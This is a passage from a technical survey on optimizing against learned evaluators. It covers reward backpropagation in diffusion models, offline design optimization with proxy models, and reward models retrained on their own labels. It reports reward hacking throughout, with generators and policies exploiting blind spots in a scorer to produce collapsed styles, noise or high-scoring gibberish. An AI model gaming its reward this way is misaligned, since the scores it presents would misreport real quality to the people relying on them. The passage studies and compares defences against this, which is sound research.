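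Here $\nabla_x r$ is the input gradient, and the other factor converts a desired change in the picture into a change in the weights. The update makes the generator's next pictures more like those that climbing the gradient would have produced. The evaluator stays frozen, and the gradient replaces stored optimized examples and labels.

Three methods from 2023 differ mainly in how much of the generation process the gradient passes through:

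- ReFL comes from *ImageReward* (2023), which also introduced a reward model trained on 137,000 expert comparisons of pictures. ReFL stops at a random late step, estimates the finished picture in one jump and sends the gradient back through that jump.
- DRaFT, by Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, finishes the picture and sends the gradient back through all 50 steps or only the last few.
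- AlignProp, by Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, sends it back through a random number of steps.

These methods raise the evaluator's score quickly. Clark and colleagues maximized the score of an aesthetic classifier more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method that used only the scores. But the speed can be a problem. When Prabhudesai and colleagues sent the gradient through every step of image generation, the generator produced the same picture for every prompt within two passes through the training prompts. Sending the gradient through a randomly chosen number of steps prevented this.

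The two groups disagree about how many steps are best. Both trained on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model based on about 798,000 human choices between pictures. Clark and colleagues got higher rewards from the last step alone than from all 50, and found that the gradient tends to explode over long chains. Prabhudesai and colleagues, however, got their lowest reward from the last step alone.

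### When scores rise and pictures get worse

Clark and colleagues trained the generator on the aesthetic classifier, using 45 animal names as prompts. The pictures improved at first, but the generator eventually collapsed to very similar, high-scoring pictures. Training on human-preference rewards sometimes added elaborate detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When they rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, too much training produced harsh textures and an octopus with more than eight arms.

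Other studies report similar faults. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), ReFL quickly raised the ImageReward score, but the model learned to make over-detailed pictures with fine-grained noise. *GARDO* (2025) lists extreme saturation and visual noise among the flaws that generators exploit.

Some recent papers attribute part of the problem to the gradient itself. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) describes how generated images deviate further from natural pictures as training continues, and argues that backpropagating the reward makes this worse. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) traces the problem to using the same reward at successive denoising steps, although early and late steps do different jobs. The generator can then learn shortcuts such as repeated structures or exaggerated local patterns.

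Image quality can also suffer without a learned evaluator. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that human-preference rewards often drive generators toward a few recurring styles and colors, but that the damage is typically more severe with rewards a program can verify. Generators trained on verifiable rewards may omit or simplify the background. Such a reward can be correct about what it checks and still leave out most of what makes a picture good, so an outside label protects only the qualities it covers.

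### Stopping early, penalties and other evaluators

Clark and colleagues compared three ways of limiting the damage. They trained on HPSv2 and measured the results with PickScore, a separate reward model based on human choices.

1. Early stopping keeps a version of the generator from partway through training.
2. A drift penalty discourages noise predictions that differ from the original generator's.
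3. Scaling down shrinks the change after training. Their method leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and learns an addition $BA$, so one can use $W_0 + \alpha BA$ with $\alpha$ below 1.

Scaling down preserved PickScore best for a given gain in HPSv2. It also lets developers try many values of $\alpha$ after a single training run, whereas each strength of the drift penalty needs its own run.

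*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* compared runs with and without a drift penalty once they had reached similar rewards, and found similar faults in the pictures. The penalty had mainly slowed the climb in reward, which may explain why it is disappointing. It can still help a developer who stops early, but largely because the model has climbed less by then.

Attempts to make the evaluator harder to exploit have had mixed results. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off as much as 95% of the units in the aesthetic classifier, and the generator still collapsed. Adding a reward for differences between pictures increased variety but reduced the aesthetic score. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) had more success with a flattened reward model, whose score changes less when the picture or the model's weights change slightly. Training with the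 original reward model raised the HPSv2.1 score but worsened other reward metrics and the look of the pictures, while training with the flattened model improved all the metrics. Like adversarial training and noise averaging, the method smooths the gradient, but it wouldn't remove a broad preference for colorful pictures, because that preference can already be smooth.

Developers can also train on several evaluators at once, as *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* recommends, so that a shortcut has to work on all of them. Clark and colleagues combined PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic classifier, and their trained generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", which the original generator followed less than half the time. But the trained generator still added detail to pictures that should have been simple.

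### Retraining on guided samples

A generator can learn from its own pictures without receiving the evaluator's gradient directly. In reward-weighted training, developers score the generator's pictures and train it on them, giving more weight to those with high scores. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that this method raises scores much more slowly than AlignProp does. On new animal prompts, it raised the aesthetic score from 5.64 to 6.04, while AlignProp raised it to 8.71, as measured by the same evaluator used in training.

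Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, analyze what happens when a generator retrains on pictures made with gradient guidance. They assume that natural data lie in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the pictures have pixels. An objective's gradient can point out of that subspace, so adding it directly to each denoising step produces unnatural pictures. Their guidance instead uses the gradient

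$$-\beta\,\nabla_{x_t}\Big(y - g^\top\, \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\Big)^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$ is the finished picture that the generator expects, $g$ is the gradient of the objective, $y$ is a target value and $\beta$ sets the strength. The expected picture depends only on the part of $x_t$ inside the subspace, so this gradient never points outside it. An ideal generator therefore blocks every blind spot outside the subspace and none of those inside.

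The theorems about convergence assume a concave objective $f$, which has no misleading local peaks, and a simple linear generator. With the generator frozen, the average guided sample approaches the point in the subspace that maximizes

$$f(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|x - \bar\mu\|^2_{\bar\Sigma^{-1}}$$

where $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the original training data. The second term penalizes distance from that mean, most strongly in directions where the training data vary little. The theorem needs $\lambda$ to exceed a bound on the curvature of $f$, so the penalty can't be made negligible and guidance alone stops short of the maximum.

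Guo and colleagues remove this limit by retraining the generator in each round on a weighted mixture of the original data and its own guided samples. The average sample then approaches the true maximum of $f$ within the subspace, and after $K$ rounds the remaining gap is roughly proportional to $1/K$.

This is good news only if $f$ is what the developer really wants. The theorems use the gradient of the objective itself, not of a learned approximation. If a reward model replaces $f$, then by the same result retraining finds the reward model's maximum, whether or not people would like the outputs there.

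A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the training data have mean 0 and variance 1, true quality peaks at 1, and the evaluator's score is $-(x-3)^2/2$, which peaks at 3. With $\lambda = 2$, guidance with the original generator produces samples that average 1, the true optimum. If each round re-centers the penalty on the latest samples, a simplified form of retraining, the average moves to 1.67, 2.11 and 2.41 over the next three rounds and approaches 3. The evaluator never changes, but its error does more harm each round, so the loop shows amplification. If true quality also peaked at 3, the same rounds would be a benign loop, and the original prior would have kept the generator from reaching the optimum.

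Guo and colleagues tested retraining only in simulation, with a known objective and 64-dimensional data that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace. As predicted, the frozen generator stopped short of the objective's maximum, while the retrained one reached it and its samples left the region of the original data. The samples also drifted further out of the subspace as retraining went on, even with guidance designed to prevent this. The theorem rules out this drift for an idealized generator, but a real network can also lose the part of its prior that keeps samples in the subspace.

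The image experiment steered the generator Stable Diffusion without retraining it. The reward came from an image classifier with a randomly chosen final layer, so it didn't represent anyone's taste. As the reward rose, the pictures lost their realistic backgrounds and became more abstract.

### How far the generator's prior protects

Clark and colleagues attacked a standard classifier by training a generator instead of changing pixels directly. They trained it until the classifier labeled its pictures of mice as "cat". The mice mostly kept their shapes but had cat-like textures. The classifier was still wrong, but the generator had steered the climb toward features that people can see and associate with cats.

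That makes it plausible that climbing a reward model through a generator would also improve pictures by human standards, and some direct evidence supports this. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a generator using HPSv2 as the reward model, then asked online workers to compare its pictures with the original generator's, collecting 500 responses to each question. The workers chose the trained generator's pictures 79.2% of the time for quality and 65.6% of the time for matching the prompt. They also preferred them to pictures from ReFL and from a reinforcement-learning method.

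Comparing evaluators suggests how much of a score increase to trust. Clark and colleagues' original generator scored 0.2695 on HPSv2. Training on HPSv2 raised this to 0.3536, and training on PickScore raised it to 0.2870, about a fifth as much. The smaller gain is still meaningful, since the best untuned generator in their comparison scored 0.2786. The additional gain from training on HPSv2 may not all be error, because the two reward models may reward different real qualities. Some of the smaller gain could also be shared error, since both models learned from people's choices between generated pictures.

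Neither test would easily detect a loss of variety. People compare pictures for one prompt and the reward model scores pictures one at a time, so neither the comparisons nor the scores show that the generator now uses the same style for every prompt. This is a serious gap, because collapse to a few styles is among the most common faults in these studies.

The generator's prior seems to protect well against noise that people would never accept, provided that the evaluator's gradient is reasonably smooth. The indigo bird shows that even a frozen generator can fail when the gradient isn't smooth. The prior protects less against exaggerated versions of things people like, such as detail and strong color, because the generator can already produce them. It also weakens when training changes the generator. People preferred AlignProp's pictures after one course of training on a frozen reward model,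 but that result doesn't show whether they would still prefer the pictures after several rounds in which each generator learned from the previous one's guided samples.

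## Design problems in which a learned scorer is climbed and retrained

Engineers and biologists often have records of past designs with measured results, such as robot bodies and their walking speeds, but can make few new measurements. In *offline model-based optimization*, they train an evaluator on these records to predict a design's score, then search for a new design that the evaluator scores higher than anything in the records. The search is often gradient ascent on the design itself. Papers in this field call the evaluator a "proxy" or "surrogate".

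Unlike people's taste in pictures, a robot's walking speed can be computed in a simulator. Researchers can therefore hide the true score during training and use it afterwards to check what the climb achieved. Some of their methods also retrain on self-labeled designs.

### Gradient ascent on the standard tasks

Most studies use tasks from *Design-Bench* (2022). In Ant and D'Kitty, the design is a set of numbers that describe a four-legged robot's body, 60 for Ant and 56 for D'Kitty. In Hopper, it is the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a robot. The goal in TF Bind 8 is to find a DNA sequence of eight units that binds strongly to a protein, and in Superconductor it is to find a material with a high critical temperature. Scores are usually scaled so that the best design in a larger dataset, which is withheld from the method, scores 1. A new design can score above 1.

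For some tasks, the true score is itself an estimate. A second learned model supplies it for Superconductor and for two biological tasks, GFP (a fluorescent protein) and UTR (a stretch of genetic sequence that affects protein production). The score comes from a simulator for the robots and from a complete set of measurements for TF Bind 8.

The simplest method fits the evaluator $f$ to the records by least squares and then moves the design along the input gradient. With small enough steps, the predicted score rises every time, but the true score may not. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) and *Importance-aware Co-teaching for Offline Model-based Optimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) both tested this method, each using it to propose 128 designs.

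| Task | Best design in the records | Best of 128 (Trabucco and colleagues) | Best of 128 (Yuan and colleagues) | Median of 128 (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.920 | 0.559 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.954 | 0.856 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.035 | 1.791 | 0.354 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.321 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.528 |

Trabucco and colleagues' best design from the climb on Ant scored about half as high as a design they already had. Yuan and colleagues got a score of 0.920 with nominally the same method, so tuning can matter more than the choice of method. *Design-Bench* had already called for careful tuning after finding that simple gradient ascent did comparatively well.

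The "best of 128" columns also make the climb look better than it is, because picking the best design requires the true score. A loop that relied on self-labels could not make that check, so the median better represents what it would train on. On Hopper, the median design scored 0.354, although the records already contained a design that scored 1.

### Evaluators that label designs for one another

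Yuan and colleagues retrain evaluators on self-labels near the design that they are optimizing. Their method, *importance-aware co-teaching*, uses three evaluators that start from different random weights:

1. Train all three on the records, and start from one of the best recorded designs.
2. Add random noise to the current design to make a set of nearby designs.
3. Have one evaluator label these designs with its own predictions.
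4. Have each of the other two select the designs on which it most nearly agrees with those labels, and pass them to its partner for fine-tuning.
5. Give each selected design a weight, and adjust the weights so that fine-tuning on the designs also improves predictions on the original records.
6. Repeat with each of the other evaluators as the labeler. The designs themselves climb the average of the three scores.

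Step 5 is the only one that checks the self-labels against measurements. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on self-labeled design $i$ and $L$ is the loss on the records, the weight changes by

$$\omega_i \leftarrow \omega_i + c\,\big(\nabla_\theta L \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell_i\big), \qquad c > 0$$

A design gains weight if a training step on it would also improve the evaluator's fit to the records. If the gradient from the design is at right angles to the gradient from the records, the weight stays the same however wrong the design's label is. The check can therefore miss errors about features that the records barely cover, which are the errors a climb is most likely to exploit.

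The full method ranked first on average among 15 methods when Yuan and colleagues compared the best of 128 designs. Climbing the average of three ordinary evaluators, with no self-labels, is a more informative comparison than climbing one evaluator. The table shows the true score of the best design for each version. (TF Bind 10 uses DNA sequences of ten units, and NAS asks for a neural network design that classifies pictures accurately.)

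| Task | Average of three evaluators, no self-labels | Self-labels, no reweighting | Self-labels, no co-teaching | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.943 | 0.914 | 0.927 | 0.961 |
| D'Kitty | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.962 | 0.968 |
| Hopper | 1.815 | 1.509 | 1.453 | 2.104 |
| Superconductor | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.905 | 0.958 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.691 |
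| NAS | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.779 | 0.667 |

Without reweighting, training on self-labels did worse than simple averaging on all three robot tasks and at most 0.011 better on the others. The full method beat averaging on every task, though on D'Kitty, Superconductor and NAS the gain was smaller than the reported variation between runs. So the gains seem to depend on reweighting, which brings the measured scores back into training. Co-teaching also helped, except on NAS, where removing it improved the result.

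The gains are less clear for typical designs. The full method's median score was higher than simple averaging's on four tasks, equal on one and lower on two. Climbing the lowest of several evaluators' predictions, also without self-labels, had a better average rank by median score (3.7 against 4.3).

### Why one evaluator isn't enough

Yuan and colleagues use predicted scores as soft labels. Training an evaluator on its own scores wouldn't change it, while training it on another evaluator's scores changes it only where the two disagree.

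A simplified calculation suggests that the exchange makes the evaluators agree more without making their average score more accurate. Suppose three evaluators score a design 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and its true score is 0.5. Each takes a turn as the labeler, and the others move a tenth of the way towards its score. After one full cycle, the gap between the highest and lowest scores has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.29, but the average is still about 0.80. Disagreement can be a sign that a design is unfamiliar, and the exchange weakens that sign.

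The method can do better than this because real networks also generalize from each label to nearby designs, and because it selects which labels to use. Yuan and colleagues found that, measured against the true scores, the selected labels on D'Kitty had a mean squared error 0.124 lower than the ignored ones. On TF Bind 8, the difference was only 0.006. These differences support using agreement as a filter but don't show how accurate the selected labels were.

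When Yuan and colleagues sampled the self-labeled designs around the recorded designs instead of along the climb, the score fell from 0.958 to 0.871 on TF Bind 8 and from 0.968 to 0.955 on D'Kitty. Adjusting the evaluators apparently helps most in the region where the climb will use them. With the full method, the true score rose within about 50 steps on D'Kitty and 20 on TF Bind 8, then held steady. The loop looks benign on these tasks, where the original measurements constrain it throughout.

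### Training a generator on its own scored sequences

Kim, Berto and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Training of Score-Conditioned Generator for Offline Design of Biological Sequences*, keep the evaluator frozen and retrain a generator instead. Their method, BootGen, designs DNA, RNA and proteins:

1. Train an evaluator on the records and freeze it.
2. Train a generator to produce a sequence for any requested score, giving high-ranking sequences more weight.
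3. Request sequences with the highest possible score.
4. Label them with the evaluator's predictions and add the top ones to the generator's training data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Generate candidates from several generators trained this way, and keep those that the evaluator scores highest.

The method climbs by selection and uses no input gradient. In a training set of $N$ sequences, step 2 weights each sequence in proportion to $1/(kN + \text{rank})$. If $kN = 10$, the top sequence gets ten times the weight of the hundredth, however much higher its score is. This limits the influence of an extreme score, but a bad sequence still gets the most weight if the evaluator ranks it first.

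Averaged over six tasks, BootGen's best designs scored 0.895, compared with 0.792 for gradient ascent. The medians were 0.731 and 0.531. Kim and colleagues also tested combinations of BootGen's parts. The scores below are averages over all 128 designs, and "filter" means the selection in step 6.

| Task | No self-labels, no filter | Self-labels only | Filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-A | 0.483 | 0.408 | 0.576 | 0.607 |
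| RNA-B | 0.468 | 0.379 | 0.586 | 0.612 |
| RNA-C | 0.441 | 0.417 | 0.536 | 0.554 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.662 | 0.666 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| UTR | 0.586 | 0.689 | 0.621 | 0.698 |
| GFP | 0.281 | 0.470 | 0.783 | 0.804 |

Without the filter, self-labeled data lowered scores on all three RNA tasks. With the filter, it raised every score, though usually by less than the filter alone did. Most of BootGen's advantage on these tasks therefore comes from discarding candidates with low evaluator scores, which requires no retraining. Kim and colleagues warn that adding self-labeled sequences may make results worse if the generator's samples are poor and the evaluator is inaccurate.

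UTR is the exception, gaining more from self-labels than from filtering. In *Design-Bench*, a neural network computes UTR's true score and may make some of the same mistakes as the evaluator, so this gain is weaker evidence than a similar one on TF Bind 8 would be.

Using several generators also helped. On UTR, combining them raised the best score from 0.729 to 0.858 and the average number of edits between two designs from 17.8 to 31.6. Individual generators varied widely in quality, so a developer who ran the loop once could easily get a bad one.

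### Lowering or flattening the score around optimized designs

Trabucco and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to self-labeling. Their *conservative objective models* treat a high score on an optimized design as a likely mistake. During training, they take designs from the records, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current evaluator, and then update the evaluator to minimize

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]$$

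where $\mu$ is the distribution of optimized designs and $D$ is that of the records. The first term lowers scores on optimized designs and raises them on recorded ones. If the evaluator could set every recorded design's score separately, the minimum would be at

$$f(x) = y(x) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)} - 1\right)$$

A design that is twice as common among the optimized designs as in the records loses $\alpha$ points. The penalty depends on how often the climb reaches a design, not on whether the design is bad, so good new designs lose points too. Trabucco and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that with a large enough $\alpha$ the evaluator doesn't overrate the optimized designs on average. If $\alpha$ is too large, the climb never moves away from the recorded designs.

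Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, keep the score and flatten its slope. They first train the evaluator to withstand noise in its inputs and small changes to its weights. Then, before each step of the climb, they adjust the weights to minimize

$$\big\|\nabla_x f(x;\theta)\big\| + \alpha\big(f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_{\text{previous}})\big)^2$$

The first term reduces the score's sensitivity to small changes in the design. The second term uses the evaluator's previous score as a soft self-label for the optimized design, and would change nothing on its own. The weights must also stay close to their values after the initial training, which limits how much error can accumulate over the steps.

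On Hopper, RoMA's best design had a simulated return of 2,467, compared with 1,051 for gradient ascent and 1,362 for the best design in the records. Most of the improvement came from the initial training, and the adjustments during the climb added to it.

### Where these methods stand in 2026

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 methods, not including BootGen, on five tasks: Ant, D'Kitty, Superconductor, TF Bind 8 and TF Bind 10. It ranked each method by the true score of the best of its 128 designs.

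| Method | Mean rank out of 25 | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| UGTL | 3.1 | Learn paths through measured designs |
| LTR | 4.8 | Train the evaluator to rank measured designs |
| Parallel-mentoring | 8.0 | Train three evaluators on their majority votes |
| Co-teaching | 10.0 | Exchange self-labels near the optimized design |
| Conservative objective models | 10.3 | Lower the scores of optimized designs |
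| Gradient ascent on an average | 11.8 | Climb several ordinary evaluators |
| Gradient ascent | 12.0 | Climb one ordinary evaluator |
| RoMA | 20.1 | Smooth the evaluator around the design |

Co-teaching still ranks above gradient ascent but well below the leaders. It scored far higher than climbing an average on Ant (0.915 against 0.306) but lower on TF Bind 8 (0.897 against 0.985). Similarly, conservative objective models scored higher than climbing a single evaluator on Ant (0.916 against 0.273) but lower on Superconductor (0.460 against 0.510). Both methods help most where the simple climb fails, and can lower scores where it works. RoMA's rank is less certain, because it came third of 15 when Yuan and colleagues ran it.

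*Parallel-mentoring for Offline Model-based Optimization*, by Chen, Beckham and colleagues (2023), replaces co-teaching's predicted scores with comparisons. Three evaluators vote on which of two designs is better, and the majority's choice becomes a training label. The vote filters out a mistake that only one evaluator makes, but it reinforces a mistake that two share.

The leading method, UGTL, gives the gradient a more limited role. It links recorded designs into paths of improvement, preferring steps in the direction of the average gradient of ten evaluators, and trains a diffusion model on those paths. Every design in the paths has a measured score, so the gradient influences which examples the model learns from but doesn't supply their labels. UGTL uses the evaluators' scores only at the end, to select from the new designs.

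Qian and colleagues also explain why good average accuracy isn't enough. A climb may pass through a small region where the evaluator is badly wrong, even if it is right almost everywhere else. For a convex problem, where the aim is to minimize a function with no misleading local low points, they prove that $T$ steps of projected gradient descent end within

$$\frac{(G+\zeta)R}{\sqrt{T}} + \zeta R$$

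of the true optimum. Here $R$ is the width of the search region, $G$ bounds the true gradient, and $\zeta$ bounds the error in the evaluator's gradient along the path. With $R = G = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.21 after 100 steps and 0.111 after 10,000. More steps can never bring it below 0.1, because they don't correct the gradient.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, identify the mismatch between recorded and near-optimal designs as the main source of error. They find that no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions if the best designs lie too far from the recorded ones. Self-labeled designs can extend the training data into that region, but they can't supply the missing measurements.

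## Reward models retrained on preference pairs they chose themselves

Human comparisons of written answers, like measurements of new designs, are slow and expensive to collect. Several groups have therefore had a reward model label extra pairs of answers, then retrained that model or a successor on those pairs. Most of these methods pick examples by score instead of following an input gradient, so they don't raise the score as far.

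### Best-of-N sampling as a limited climb

Keeping the highest-scoring of N answers raises the score as climbing does, but it can only return something the language model wrote. It makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as before. The standard bound on how far it moves the output from the original model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

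Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that a given answer outscores. For a single sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N, it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ over best-of-N samples. The average of $\log u$ over those samples is $-1/N$, which gives the formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With natural logarithms, the bound is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64.

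Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large N gets. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in N tries.

The limit protects against rare blind spots. Suppose one answer in 10,000 falls in a blind spot and outscores everything else. Best-of-16 picks such an answer for 0.16% of prompts and best-of-64 for 0.64%, while unrestricted reinforcement learning could learn to produce one every time.

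Choosing from sampled answers protects much less against common faults. The toy evaluator has a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on confidence. If the two features are independent and normally distributed among the samples, the average difference between the best and worst answers in each feature is proportional to its weight times its variance. With equal variances, the difference is a multiple of (2, 1), as in the free climb. But a model often either knows a fact or doesn't, so its answers to one question may differ mostly in tone. If accuracy has a fifth of the standard deviation of confidence, the difference is a multiple of (0.08, 1), and a pair made from the best and worst answers mostly teaches confidence.

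### West-of-N

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, build training pairs from the best and worst of N answers, hence the name:

1. Train a base preference model on human comparisons.
2. For each new prompt, sample 64 answers from the language model that the reward model will later help train.
3. Find the base model's best and worst answers, using a knockout tournament if it compares answers two at a time.
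4. Optionally, drop pairs on which the base model is less confident, or answers that the language model was unlikely to write.
5. Label the best answer as preferred, and train a new reward model on equal parts human and self-labeled pairs.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, a set of answers rated by GPT-4. The base model was trained on half of the original comparisons. The table shows results for the Reddit summaries. For the last column, a separate model trained on held-out human comparisons judged the summary that the reward model scored highest out of 64 against a single ordinary one.

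| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on held-out human comparisons | Win rate of its favorite of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human comparisons | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| + self-labeled random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| + best of 64 against a random answer | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| + best of 64 against worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

West-of-N raised accuracy by up to 2.3 points across the datasets, while doubling the human data typically adds about 1 point. Gains were smaller where the base model was less accurate. Self-labeling random pairs was slightly harmful, so the gain depends on choosing pairs that are far apart.

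Part of the gain may come from the base model's design. It compared two summaries directly and was 72.5% accurate on the Reddit data, while the new reward model scored each summary alone. The new model therefore only matched the accuracy of the base model, its teacher, on this dataset. Pace and colleagues found smaller gains when the teacher also scored answers one at a time.

The West-of-N paper also attributes the method's gains to the source of the answers. Human comparisons often cover text from other models, while West-of-N pairs come from the model that developers want to improve. A small experiment that used human labels instead of self-labels suggests that the source matters. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) retrained a reward model on 2,000 human-labeled pairs that resembled the language model's current answers. After two rounds,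 language models trained with this method won 53% to 59% of comparisons against one whose reward model had learned from 2,000 random pairs.

Pace and colleagues looked for a decline at large N and found none up to 64. The labels became more accurate as N grew, as judged by GPT-4. They also repeated the procedure, sampling new answers after reinforcement learning and using the latest reward model as the base. Human comparisons still made up half of each round's training data. The gain in accuracy on held-out human comparisons shrank, but the answers that the reward model scored highest kept improving.

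Their theorem is less reassuring about blind spots. If the base model's preference probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of the truth for every pair, then with enough samples the chosen pair has the right label with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$, or 80% when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The error is large in a blind spot, and because $\epsilon$ has to cover every pair, a single blind spot is enough to make the guarantee empty.

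Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored answers has since become a standard baseline, for example in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026). *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out that earlier work did not settle how this selection affects the reward function a model learns.

### Self-labels on existing answers

Other methods hide most of the labels in existing preference pairs and let the reward model fill them in. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (SSRM; He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first trains the model on the labeled pairs. The model then labels the rest, and SSRM retrains it on the original labeled pairs plus those it labeled with at least 80% confidence. Each round restarts from the same initial checkpoint. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences.

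| Model and share of original labels | Before self-labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With all original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, one fourth | 52.4% | 55.3% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, one sixteenth | 68.8% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM, none | 58.0% | 68.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | – |

PairRM was already a reward model, so He and colleagues trained it on self-labels alone. On the "Chat Hard" part of the benchmark, its accuracy fell from 53.3% to 43.0%, which is below chance. He and colleagues explain that correct answers there tend to be simpler, while the ordinary "Chat" part favors longer ones. The training may therefore have amplified PairRM's reliance on length, though its average score doesn't show this. Over the same rounds, Llama-3's accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 40.8% to 59.2%. He and colleagues think larger models handle the conflict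 between the two parts better. Another difference is that Llama-3 was trained again on 43,750 original labels in every round, while PairRM was trained on none.

*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (SER; Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) starts with 15% of the labels and changes the rule for selecting pairs as training goes on. The reward model gives each answer a probability of being good. At first, SER keeps pairs in which one answer is above 0.55 and the other is below 0.45. Later, it keeps pairs whose probabilities differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers seem good or both seem bad.

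Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by an average of 7.88 points and ended close to that of models trained on every label. For Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's dialogues, it rose from 56.9% to 68.6%, compared with 70.5% using all the labels. The first round helped most, while the second helped least and made one model worse. The new selection rule then brought further gains.

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, as long as the confident labels are right more than half the time. That condition is too weak, because a model that is 70% accurate could easily get worse by training on labels that are 60% accurate. Their own results include a decline in the second round.

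### Robot policies that supply the examples

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to the full loop, in robot control. Reinforcement learning trains a simulated robot to maximize a reward model's score. The reward model then labels pairs of clips from the robot's past behavior and trains on the labels it is most confident about. The robot continues learning from the updated reward model. Park and colleagues also crop the clips at random, assuming that a slightly shifted clip deserves the same label.

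The experiments measured results by the simulator's true reward or by success at the task, neither of which the robot could see. On a window-opening task, a robot trained with 400 outside comparisons matched one trained directly on the true reward. The same method without self-labels or cropping needed 2,500. These results are better evidence than accuracy on a fixed test set, because a robot that exploited a blind spot in the reward model would have done badly at the task.

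A program that knew the true reward supplied the outside comparisons throughout training. Park and colleagues also used these comparisons on the clips on which three reward models disagreed most, which are likely to include unfamiliar behavior. SURF therefore shows that self-labels can be useful while outside comparisons continue, but not what would happen if they stopped.

### Confidence thresholds

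He and colleagues argue that training on all of a model's own labels would leave its performance unchanged, since a new model that fits them perfectly makes the same choices as the old one. In practice performance can drop slightly, as it did with the random Reddit pairs. Thresholds are meant to remove the labels most likely to be wrong.

The right threshold varies a lot between studies. He et al. preset theirs at 0.8. Park et al. used 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, and found that 0.95 worked less well for a walking robot. Training on a larger share of self-labeled clips also hurt performance slightly, probably because the reward model overfitted to them. Huang et al. tried three values for each of their cutoffs and chose the loosest every time, so an even looser one might have done better.

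A high threshold also limits the damage from each wrong label, because the more confident a reward model already is in its own label, the less training on that label changes it. The training step at a confidence of 0.99 is a twentieth of the step at 0.8. This applies when the same reward model continues training, as in SURF, but not when it restarts each round, as in SSRM.

Developers usually need outside labels to set the threshold. Pace and colleagues chose theirs based on validation performance, and found that filtering by confidence improved both the reward model's accuracy and the quality of its highest-scoring answers. Filtering out unlikely answers, which acts as a prior, also improved both, but raised accuracy less.

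No confidence threshold removes a blind spot in which the evaluator is certain. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by so much that the implied confidence is almost exactly 1. Newer methods refine the filter without solving this:

- *PerSPL* (2026) recalibrates the reward model's confidence using only labeled comparisons and restarts from random weights each round. This should correct general overconfidence, but labeled comparisons rarely include optimized answers.
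- *ConsistRM* (2026) trains reward models that write a critique before choosing an answer. It relies on choices that stay the same across samples and over training, so a stable mistake can pass.
- *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) labels single answers as good or bad by a score cutoff. Its theorem says that a suitable cutoff probably exists if the model already separates good answers from bad ones by a wide enough margin.

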